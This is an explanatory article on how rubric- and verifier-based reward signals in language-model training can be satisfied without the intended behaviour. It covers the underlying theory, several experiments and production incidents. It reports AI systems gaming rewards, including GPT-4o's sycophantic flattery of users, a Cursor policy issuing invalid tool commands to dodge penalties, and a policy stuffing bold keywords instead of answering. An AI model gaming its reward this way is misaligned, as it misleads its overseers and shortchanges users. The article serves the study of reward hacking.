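# Whether multi-criteria verifier rewards can be satisfied without the intended behaviour

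## What is a multi-criteria verifier reward, and what counts as gaming one?

A multi-criteria verifier reward is a single number that combines the results of several separate checks on a language model's response. Developers use these rewards in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a scoring system grades the model's responses and the training algorithm makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Some checks are ordinary programs that count words, run code against tests or compare a final answer with a key. For others, a second language model assesses whether the response meets a written requirement, such as telling a patient when to seek urgent care. The checks stand in for something their writers want, but a response can pass them without providing it. Researchers disagree about how often training leads models to produce such responses.

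### Training on a score

The policy is the model being trained, and the base model is the same model before the reinforcement learning in question. A verifier is whatever decides whether a response passes a check; a language model used as a verifier is called a judge. In each training step, the policy generates several responses to a prompt, which differ because the model draws each word or word fragment at random from a probability distribution. The verifier scores the responses, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the words of the better responses more likely in that context and the words of the worse ones less likely. The developer's intentions affect the parameters only through the verifier's scores. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes runs that make hundreds or thousands of passes over the same few questions, and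 finds it remarkable that the gains carry over to new questions.

In the older form of this training, the score comes from a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses to predict which response they would prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly published language models, introduced a variant called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It replaces the reward model with a function that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. If the question asks for the sum of all primes below 20, a program extracts the final answer and compares it with 77. If the task is to write a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, the program runs the function on inputs with known outputs. Lambert, who worked on the project, recalls that the team first planned to call these "ground truth" rewards. "Verifiable" fits better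 because many checkable tasks have no single right answer. In the Fibonacci task, for example, any function that passes the tests earns the reward.

Developers turned to rubrics for tasks that have no answer key or test suite, such as medical advice, essays and open scientific questions. A rubric is a list of pass-or-fail criteria for responses to one prompt, weighted by importance. A checklist is much the same. Lambert reprints a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. Five of its ten criteria are "hard rules", such as naming exactly five artifacts and choosing each from a different culture and period. The other five are looser "principles", such as leaving out irrelevant detail.

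Rubrics are attractive partly because people can read them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of medical training, points out that a reward model or judge that gives one overall mark tends to favour long or stylish answers. The mark also does not show why an answer received it. A rubric gives a verdict for each requirement, and designers can inspect and change the rubric. Writing rubrics by hand is expensive, so in many projects a language model writes them. One template that Lambert quotes asks for 7 to 20 criteria per science question, with weights from 1 to 5 and small negative weights for common mistakes. Lambert regards the approach as established and credits it with meaningful improvements in scientific reasoning and factuality.

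### From verdicts to one number

The usual way to combine the verdicts is a normalised weighted sum, also known as additive aggregation. With positive weights only, the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. Some rubrics also contain penalty criteria, which carry a negative weight and describe a fault such as a false or dangerous claim. Two conventions exist for these. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give credit for each fault that the response avoids:

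$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the verifier finds that the criterion's description holds for the response and 0 if not. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses the other convention, which subtracts the weight of each fault committed and divides by the positive weights alone:

$$R = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k}\right)$$

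The clip raises any result below 0 to 0 and lowers any result above 1 to 1.

An invented rubric for replying to a user who describes chest pain shows the difference. A response earns 5 points for advising an ambulance, 3 for listing other warning signs and 2 for advising rest, and loses 4 for naming a prescription drug to take.

| Response | Credit for faults avoided | Faults subtracted |
|---|---|---|
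| Advises an ambulance, nothing else | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Lists warning signs and advises rest, no ambulance | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Lists warning signs, advises rest, names a drug | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Blank | 0.29 | 0 |

A blank response gets some reward under the convention that credits avoided faults, but none under subtraction. Because subtraction clips the reward, further faults don't lower it once it reaches the floor. Both conventions give the same reward to the response that sends the user to hospital and to the response that never mentions it.

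Criteria like the ambulance one are presence-based because they reward a response for containing something. A response can meet an absence-based criterion only by avoiding a fault. The balance between the two types varies across data sets. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues used for training, every weight was positive, so the penalty half of their formula never applied.

### Why designers want partial credit

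Many of the experiments on rubric rewards use a training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced in work on mathematical reasoning. GRPO judges each response against the others that the policy gave to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from the reward $r_i$ of each response and divides by the group's standard deviation:

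$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

The result is called the advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage's size.

If four responses have rewards of 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.141, so the advantages are about −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. (These figures use the population standard deviation. The sample version gives ±1.22, and *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a related training method, lists this choice among the things the estimate depends on.) Rewards of 0.58, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.62 produce the same four advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation can therefore give a small difference in reward the same effect as a large one, whether the difference reflects a better answer or one mistaken verdict on a minor criterion. Some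 variants omit the division. Lambert describes one, Dr. GRPO, whose designers objected that the division favours questions on which the responses score almost alike.

If all the rewards in a group are equal, every numerator is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. This often happens with all-or-nothing rewards on hard tasks. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria, and the policy meets each of them independently with probability 0.7. A response then meets all ten about 3% of the time. If only a perfect response is rewarded, roughly four in five groups of eight contain no success, and the computation used on them is wasted. A weighted sum of the same verdicts will nearly always score some of the eight higher than others. Both kinds of reward also give equal scores when every response meets every criterion.

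A reward can be called dense because it gives partial credit or because it arrives at many points during a response. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in the first sense, for a weighted sum in which a response that meets half the criteria by weight earns half the reward. The response still gets a single score at the end, which applies to every word in it. Code tests can also give partial credit, in proportion to the number of tests passed.

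Elsewhere "dense" means credit for each step of a solution. In the version that *DeepSeekMath* calls process supervision, a model scores every reasoning step, and the advantage of a word is the sum of the standardised scores from its own step onwards. If three steps have standardised scores of 1.0, −0.5 and 0.8, the words in them get advantages of 1.3, 0.3 and 0.8 respectively. In *DeepSeekMath*'s comparisons, process supervision did better than a single score at the end. Density across steps lets the policy learn where in a response the credit belongs, as well as which whole responses were better, whereas density across criteria provides only the latter. However, scoring steps requires a scorer to judge unfinished work.

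### HealthBench and RubricHub

Two collections of rubrics recur in the experiments. One is HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark used mainly to test models. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics for 5,000 health conversations, most of them generated by models. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. The physicians came from 60 countries, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a judge decides whether it applies.

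HealthBench subtracts points for faults and divides the result by the total positive points available. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes clipping negative scores to zero for every conversation, whereas *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) lets single conversations score below zero and clips only the average. Under the second reading, a very bad answer can lower the average more than an answer that scores zero. HealthBench has two kinds of criteria, those specific to one conversation and physician-consensus criteria about whether the response gets the main decision right, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

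RubricHub is a training dataset of about 110,000 prompts in medicine, science, instruction following, writing and chat, which Li and colleagues assembled and had language models write a rubric for each. Several models drafted criteria using a reference answer, and a second step merged the drafts. A final step compared two strong answers and added harder criteria to separate excellent answers from good ones, so that scores would not bunch at the top. Programs check objective criteria such as format or word count, and a judge checks the rest. Prompts in medicine and writing have more than 30 criteria on average. That is many more than in HealthBench, but models wrote them, and such a long list can include many easy criteria.

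### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

Reward hacking, or gaming, means raising the training reward while the intended behaviour stays the same or gets worse. It doesn't require intent. If responses that pass a check for the wrong reason score as well as honest ones and are easier to produce, training will make them more common. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition, in which optimisation shifts the policy towards outputs that score well but are worse by the true objective. The wider definition also includes a policy whose reward rises while its quality stays the same. It doesn't include a policy whose quality rises by less than its reward, even if part of the reward gain came from wrongly passed checks.

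Over-optimisation is training past the point where further gains in training reward bring lower true quality. It differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Lambert explains that an over-optimised policy can score well on new prompts too, but the score doesn't accurately measure true quality.

The best-known measurement of this is now four years old. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, could not afford to ask people about every stage of training, so they let a large reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Smaller reward models learned from the labels, and these in turn served as the training reward. Because the gold model defined true quality in this artificial world, the researchers could watch it throughout.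 The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the training reward went on climbing. For reinforcement learning the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. At about 2.7 times that distance the formula returns to zero, where the policy would be no better than before training began.

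Random error in the reward does not explain the fall. Gao and colleagues worked out that if the training reward equalled the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise, selecting for that reward would still raise the gold score, though by less than it raised the reward. A decline requires another kind of error, such as one that grows as the policy moves away from the responses the reward model was trained on.

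More comparison data and larger reward models both improved gold scores. A penalty on divergence had only the same effect as stopping training early, although the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings. Later work has found the same general pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train no separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They found that the divergence a policy can safely reach grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data adds about 2.3 units.

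All these experiments use a single learned score, so the result may not carry over unchanged to a list of checks. Lambert calls over-optimisation unavoidable when the reward is a learned model, but describes training on mathematical answers and unit tests as robust to it. However, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls if such a verifier accepts some wrong answers. Rubric rewards lie between these two kinds of reward. Their criteria are explicit, like those of a test suite, but a language model usually decides whether a response meets them.

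### Standing in for true quality

Researchers can measure the true quality of a response directly only in an artificial set-up. Moya and colleagues show that the observations available during RLVR are in general not enough to tell which accepted answers are errors without extra information, such as an audit of some responses. Experiments therefore compare the training reward with a reference score, which comes from a stronger or independent evaluator and is not used in training. Older papers call the training reward the "proxy" score and the reference score the "gold" score.

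One kind of reference is a stronger judge. Mahmoud and colleagues use a panel of three models from different companies, which applies the same rubric as the training judge. They treat the panel as a better reference, but not as the truth. Its agreement with human graders is 79 to 81 on macro-F1, where 100 is perfect, which is about as well as human graders agree with one another.

Another option is to hold some criteria out of training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trains on one set of medical criteria and tests on HealthBench's physician-consensus criteria. A model still does the grading instead of a clinician, so the paper refers to "appropriateness" and makes no claim about clinical usefulness. Model judges can also compare two responses without a rubric, as can human experts at much greater cost. All of these methods have some bias, so a finding deserves more trust when several of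 them support it.

### Three ways to come apart

A reward can depart from the intention when the verifier credits a criterion that the response didn't meet. Suppose a criterion requires the response to recommend a test and explain why, and the judge passes a response that recommends the test without giving a reason. The rubric is correct, but the verifier has failed to enforce it. A program can make the same kind of mistake, for example by accepting a wrong answer in an unexpected format.

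The verifier can also judge every criterion correctly while the rubric omits something that matters. If a rubric lists twelve facts a good answer should mention but has no criterion for false statements, a response with all twelve facts and three fabrications earns full marks. Mahmoud and colleagues call this a limitation of rubric design and distinguish it from verifier failure.

The chest-pain table shows a further possibility, in which the rubric contains the most important criterion and the verdicts are all correct, but points for warning signs and rest make up for leaving out the ambulance. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this compensation. The fault is in the arithmetic and depends on the weights. If the ambulance had carried 50 points, the other two criteria could not have made up for its absence. Compensation is not always clearly distinct from a missing check, since a designer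 could also add a criterion that fails any answer without the referral.

This distinction matters when interpreting experiments because each kind of reference score exposes only some of these faults. Regrading the same responses on the same rubric with a stronger judge reveals wrongly credited checks, but not what the rubric leaves out. Grading without a rubric can reveal an omission or a bad trade-off between criteria, but doesn't show which of the two occurred. To isolate the effect of the sum, an experimenter has to keep the criteria and the judge fixed and change only how the verdicts are combined.

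## Does adding more checks close the gap between reward and intention?

Adding a criterion for something important that a rubric left out often fixes that fault, but the longer list will usually still omit something else, and training can degrade whatever is omitted in order to raise the score. Even a complete list can fail if its weights are wrong. Developers of commercial models have had both problems, sometimes because of a signal they had added as an improvement.

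### Rewarding some of what matters

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who cares about $L$ attributes of the world. A state of the world is a list of numbers $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, one per attribute, and the designer's utility $U(s)$ rises whenever any attribute rises. Limited resources restrict the possible states to those with $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute, so at the limit more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute $i$ has a minimum value $b_i$. The designer gives an optimiser a reward that depends on only $J$ of the $L$ attributes, and the optimiser maximises that reward.

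Their Theorem 1 covers any continuous reward that rises with each of the $J$ attributes it includes. If optimisation converges to a final state $s^*$, then $s^*_k = b_k$ for every attribute $k$ that the reward omits, where $b_k$ is the attribute's minimum value.

To prove this, suppose the optimiser has settled at a state where an omitted attribute is still above its floor. Lowering that attribute slightly would free some resources without changing the reward. The optimiser could then raise the reward by using those resources on an attribute that does count, so the original state was not the best available. The argument requires only that the omitted attribute uses resources which could earn reward elsewhere.

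Whether this hurts the designer depends on the numbers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content, whose designer cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. For illustration, let every floor be zero and let the system start at (1, 1, 7, 7), with low revenue and engagement but high diversity and well-being. Utility is then 16. If the reward is the sum of the attributes it mentions, full optimisation leads to these states:

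| Attributes in the reward | Final state | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, engagement | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 |
| Revenue, engagement, diversity | (5.77, 5.77, 5.77, 0) | 17.3 |
| All four | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

Adding checks helps here. The designer ends up worse off than at the start when the reward includes two attributes, but better off when it includes three, even though well-being falls to zero.

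Optimising an incomplete reward can raise utility before lowering it. Suppose the reward covers revenue and engagement, which rise together while diversity and well-being fall together. Utility climbs from 16 to 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5), then falls back to 16 at (7, 7, 1, 1), where the reward is 14. Gaining the last 0.14 points of reward lowers utility by almost 2 more points. This is over-optimisation in the sense that Gao and colleagues measured, and here it comes entirely from the two omitted attributes, since the reward measures the other two perfectly.

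### When omitted attributes can fall much further

The loss in this example is small because no attribute can go below zero. Theorem 2 covers lower floors. It concerns the set

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\},$$

which contains every possible state worth at least $u$ to the designer. The theorem's condition is that this set is compact for every $u$. Here that means the set doesn't stretch to infinity, so changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than $u$. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the condition holds exactly when a bleak guarantee does. For any utility level $u$, any reward of the kind described that omits at least one attribute, and any omitted attribute $k$, there is a number $B$ such that if $b_k < B$, full optimisation brings utility to $u$ or lower.

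Compactness ensures that some state has the highest reward among those worth at least $u$. If the omitted attribute can fall further, the optimiser can trade some of it away for a higher reward than that state gives. The state with the highest reward overall must therefore be worth less than $u$. The condition holds in many cases where attributes bring diminishing returns or become steadily harder to increase.

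A limit on the sum of squares can't illustrate this, because large negative values would use up resources too. Suppose instead that $e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + e^{s_3} + e^{s_4}$ can be at most 4, and that the system starts with all four attributes at zero. If the reward covers two attributes and the others have a floor of −10, utility ends near −18.6. Covering a third attribute raises it to about −9.1. With a floor of −100, utility ends near −198.6 with two attributes covered and −99.1 with three. The extra check roughly halves the loss, but lowering the floor can still make the loss arbitrarily large until the reward covers the last attribute.

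### Complete lists with wrong weights

A reward can cover every attribute the designer cares about and still lead to a bad outcome. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards that rise with each of these attributes but trade them off at different rates than the designer would. It addresses Neth's (2026) criticism that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result, though insightful, considers too few kinds of imperfect reward.

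Their theorem uses the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can increase unless another decreases. When the possible states are bounded, some reward of this kind is certain to bring the designer's utility to $\eta$ or below if and only if some state on the frontier has utility $\eta$ or less. In the recommendation example with floors of zero, the worst frontier states have one attribute at 10 and the rest at zero, for a utility of 10. A reward that includes all four attributes can therefore do as badly as one that includes only one.

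This can happen with an ordinary weighted sum. If the reward gives revenue a weight of 3 and the other attributes a weight of 1, utility ends at 17.3, the same as when the reward leaves out one attribute. With a weight of 10 on revenue, utility ends at about 12.8, below both its starting value of 16 and the 14.1 reached with the two-attribute reward. Cross and colleagues stress that they proved only that harmful rewards exist, and they do not estimate how often a training process would produce one.

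Some added checks reward a step that the designer wants only as a means to the final goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a case where a small reward for an intermediate goal makes staying there forever the best policy, because the large reward for the final goal is followed by a long period with no reward. For example, if reaching the final goal earns 100 once every hundred steps and waiting at the intermediate goal earns 5 per step, finishing averages 1 per step while waiting averages 5. An agent that collects rewards throughout a long task is more exposed to this problem than a model that gives a single answer, which has little room to do this because it is scored only once.

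### How well the model fits a rubric

Rubric training differs from these models in ways that mostly improve the outlook. The theorems assume that more of a rewarded attribute always brings more reward, but a rubric criterion adds no further reward once the verifier marks it as met. Suppose the recommendation system were rewarded only for bringing revenue and engagement up to 5 each. The states (5, 5, 5, 5) and (5, 5, 0, 0) would then receive the same full reward, with utilities of 20 and 10. The optimiser would no longer gain by sacrificing diversity, so the proof of Theorem 1 fails. But it would not gain by preserving diversity either, so the outcome would depend on which full-scoring behaviour training happened to reach. A system that moved no more resources than necessary would end at (5, 5, 5, 5).

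This relief applies only once a response meets the criteria. When a rubric is as long as RubricHub's, a response will often have unmet criteria left to satisfy within the same limited space.

The recommendation system also started with its resources fully used, whereas a base model probably doesn't write the best answers it could. Training can also make the model more capable, so several qualities may improve together. If the system had started at (1, 1, 3, 3), with a utility of 8, even the two-attribute reward would have raised utility to 14.1. This is a good reason to expect that an incomplete rubric can produce real improvement, at least early in training. Training also stops after a fixed number of steps, and many developers penalise movement away from the base model, so the policy may never reach the extreme states that the theorems describe.

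The size of the remaining gap is harder to judge. Omitting elegance from a rubric probably risks little, but a rubric made up mostly of criteria that check whether content is present may omit truthfulness. In medicine, a false statement can do more harm than several useful ones can offset.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose changing the reward repeatedly. At each stage, the designer rewards the attributes that currently bring the most utility per unit of resource, then updates the list before further gains in those attributes lose more utility elsewhere than they add. In the recommendation example, this means rewarding revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, then stopping. They proved that utility rises at each stage if the optimiser wastes no resources and moves slowly enough between updates. The designer must also be able to judge how much every attribute currently matters,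 including those outside the reward. If the optimiser might waste resources, the safest choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

### Effort and measurement

Economists reached similar conclusions about employees. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that when a worker has several tasks and pay depends on measured results, effort shifts from the tasks that are hard to measure to the ones that are easy. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, applied this multitask model to AI systems. In their version, quality has $N$ dimensions and the evaluation covers $K$ of them, with $K < N$. The policy divides a fixed budget of effort among the dimensions, with diminishing returns in each. It behaves as if dimension $i$ had the weight

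$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers } i \\ (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

where $w_i$ is the dimension's true importance, $r_i$ is its weight in the reward, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the reward drives behaviour instead of the designer's real goal. Wang and Huang proved that each dimension outside the evaluation gets less effort than would be ideal, provided the ideal gives it some effort and returns on the first bit of effort are high enough. True value always falls short of the ideal.

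This proof needs four axioms: quality has several dimensions, evaluation covers fewer of them, behaviour responds to evaluation, and resources are finite. It also needs the assumption that a formula of this kind describes behaviour. Its benchmark is the best possible division of effort, so a policy could improve greatly on its base model and still satisfy the theorem. If reward hacking means a higher reward with no improvement in behaviour, the result is weaker than the paper's claim that hacking is inevitable.

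An invented example shows the effect of extra checks in this model. Accuracy, agreeable tone and concision matter equally, $\lambda$ is one half, the effort budget is 1, and each dimension's quality is the square root of the effort spent on it.

| Checks and their weights | Effort on accuracy, tone, concision | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 1 | 67%, 17%, 17% | 1.63 |
| Accuracy 1, tone 1 | 44%, 44%, 11% | 1.67 |
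| Accuracy 1, tone 5 | 10%, 88%, 2% | 1.41 |
| Accuracy 1, tone 1, concision 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.73 |

Adding a second check, on tone, helps a little if its weight is sensible, but a heavy weight leaves the designer worse off than having no tone check, even though tone does matter.

The paper proposes a distortion index, $D_i = \tilde{w}_i / w_i$, which a developer could estimate before deployment. All dimensions outside the evaluation have the lowest value, $1 - \lambda$. If the dimensions are equally important and have the same returns to effort, those with a higher index get more effort. A value above 1 isn't always a sign of excessive effort, although Wang and Huang treat it as one. If accuracy had a weight of 2 in the third row of the table, its index would be 1.5, yet it would get only about 20% of the effort because so much more would go to tone. The index is more useful for ranking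 risks than for deciding whether a dimension gets too much or too little effort.

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows when a model can use tools such as search engines or file editors. They assume, as a fifth axiom, that quality has at least $T + \alpha T(T-1)/2$ dimensions when there are $T$ tools. Each tool adds one dimension for its correct use, and a fraction $\alpha$ of the pairs of tools each add one for how the two work together. If every pair adds one, 10 tools give 55 dimensions and 100 tools give 5,050. A team that adds five checks per tool would cover 91% of the dimensions with 10 tools and 10% with 100. Coverage tends to zero whenever the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

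The axiom and the budget assumption imply that coverage falls, but they don't imply the further claim that hacking grows more severe without bound. That claim requires distortion to rise steadily as coverage falls. The earlier theorem does not establish this, and the table's third row has more coverage and a worse result than the first. Counting dimensions also treats a trivial interaction as equal to a vital one, and a single test of whether the finished program works can detect failures in many interactions at once. Wang and Huang reply that a single overall score is only one dimension of feedback. But a weighted rubric also reaches the policy as one number, so by the same reasoning a long rubric would have almost no coverage.

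Their model also allows effort on a checked dimension to improve an unchecked one, as careful reasoning might improve both accuracy and coherence. The axioms don't determine how often this happens, so it has to be measured.

### Two rewards with different limits

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on combined rewards in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, a small language model even at the time, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, compared the line's wording with that of a reference reply. The other used a classifier to check whether the line had the same intent as the reference reply, such as asking a question or giving information. The reference score averaged other automatic measures of text quality and diversity.

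They first trained policies on each reward alone. Each time, the reference score rose and then fell, and they call the reward value at the peak the proxy point. They then fitted a surface that predicted the reference score from both rewards together. This surface peaked at a different pair of values from the two proxy points, which they attribute to correlation between the rewards. The best place to stop raising one reward therefore depended on the level of the other. They did not vary the correlation itself, so their evidence that the peaks interact is stronger than their evidence that correlation is the cause.

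A fixed weighted sum handles this badly because it keeps rewarding a component after it has stopped being a good guide. Moskovitz and colleagues instead treated the proxy points as targets. Their most successful method keeps the policy as close as possible to the original model while holding each reward at its target. Each reward has a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that the algorithm adjusts during training. The weight rises while the reward is below its target and falls while the reward is above it. If the weight becomes negative, it penalises further increases in the reward.

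This method reached a better reference score than ordinary training with fixed weights, even though the researchers gave both the same number of preliminary tuning runs. It also held up better when they trained for three times as long. Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results, and targets from the joint surface worked better than those found separately. Finding the targets requires at least occasional access to the reference score, and once a developer uses the score this way, it's no longer fully independent evidence of quality. The experiment also had only two rewards and no human ratings, so it provides little evidence about how to set thirty targets at once.

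### Added signals in production

Large developers routinely combine many reward signals. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, describes a reasoning model first trained on two equally weighted rule-based rewards, one for a correct answer and one for the required format. The company avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had found them open to hacking in large training runs. During training on the two rule-based rewards, the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

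The policy's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek-AI added a reward for the share of words in the target language. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance, which the company accepted. A later stage added learned rewards for helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, because longer training on the preference reward could lead to reward hacking.

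Adding a reward signal can do harm even if the signal is useful on its own. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

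OpenAI gave no formula for combining the signals, but if they form a weighted average, adding a check can weaken the effect of an accurate one. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. The honest reply gets the higher reward as long as user ratings have less than 37.5% of the weight. Above that, the flattering reply does, even though the primary signal is as accurate as before.

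OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update. It began withdrawing it on April 28. The user trial had the same weakness as the new reward, since both relied on what people liked at the time. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed the ratings alone. The update also changed how the model handled memory and fresher data, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

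OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in metaphors, and use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit to one small reward, which was meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The reward favoured creature words, which often accompanied playful writing. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, it scored responses with these words above responses to the same task without them.

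OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, yet the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate without that prompt. Some model-written text containing the creature words also went into later training data, which reinforced the habit. The harm was slight, but an added check had changed behaviour on prompts it wasn't applied to. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5's training had already begun.

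The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026), from the makers of the coding tool Cursor, lists rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for faults such as creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. During training, the policy began to write long chains of reasoning in code comments, or to stop using any tool but the terminal. The team occasionally added further rewards to correct such behaviour. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy, except that the team could react only to faults it noticed.

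The Composer team also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because it gave small differences in behaviour too much influence when every attempt at a task was equally correct. The finished model did much better than earlier versions on the company's own benchmark of real programming work, so training with many signals did not prevent large gains. The report doesn't separate the effect of the added rewards from the rest of the training.

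Cursor also trains on the reactions of real users, and the policy learned to exploit gaps in that reward. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they originally discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command to a tool. Failed attempts at hard tasks earned a negative reward but invalid commands earned none, so the policy learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. The developers fixed this by counting these commands as failures. Here one more check closed the gap because the fault was specific and easy for a program to recognise.

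The intended behaviour was harder to specify in another case, where part of the reward depended on the model's edits to users' code. The policy learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. A flat penalty on questions would have caused a different problem, because they are useful when a request is ambiguous. The policy would have made fewer and fewer edits, but Jackson and colleagues caught the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate of editing. Despite these episodes, training on real use increased the share of edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% in their trials with users.

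## What happens when programs check an answer's constraints but not its substance?

Large developers seldom publish enough about their rewards to show which signal caused a fault. Research on verifiable instruction following is easier to interpret because the reward is simple and public. Each prompt contains a request, such as explaining relativistic speed, and one to five constraints on the form of the answer, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. A program checks each constraint, and the reward is usually the fraction of constraints the response meets. The reward does not depend on whether the response explains relativistic speed. Policies trained this way learn to follow many more constraints, including kinds that never appeared in training, but their answers to the requests usually get worse.

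### IFEval, IFBench and the training recipe

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the first widely used benchmark of this kind. It uses only instructions that a short program can check, because human grading is slow and expensive and model judges can be wrong. IFEval has 25 types of instruction, covering features such as length, keywords and letter case, and 541 prompts with one to three instructions each.

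Even simple programs make mistakes. One that looks for the closing line "P.S. I do like the cake" will reject a response that puts the line in bold. IFEval therefore has a strict score and a loose score. The loose score also accepts a response that passes after the program removes its bold marks, its first line or its last line. Removing a line can allow a response that is too long to pass.

By 2025 some very small models scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that developers had overfitted their models to its 25 types of constraint. They built IFBench, which adds 58 new types to 300 prompts from real users, and found that leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1, scored below 50%. They also wrote another 29 types for training, called IFTrain, and used GRPO to train models on ordinary requests with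 several IFTrain and IFEval constraints appended.

The recipe taught a skill that carried over to new constraints. An 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, although it was not trained on any of IFBench's constraint types. Its scores on general knowledge and school mathematics fell by only one or two points. But its score on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge compares answers to open-ended requests, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

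In one failure reported by Pyatkin and colleagues, the prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and required certain keywords, highlighted text and at least 972 words. The response repeated the keywords in bold over and over without calculating anything.

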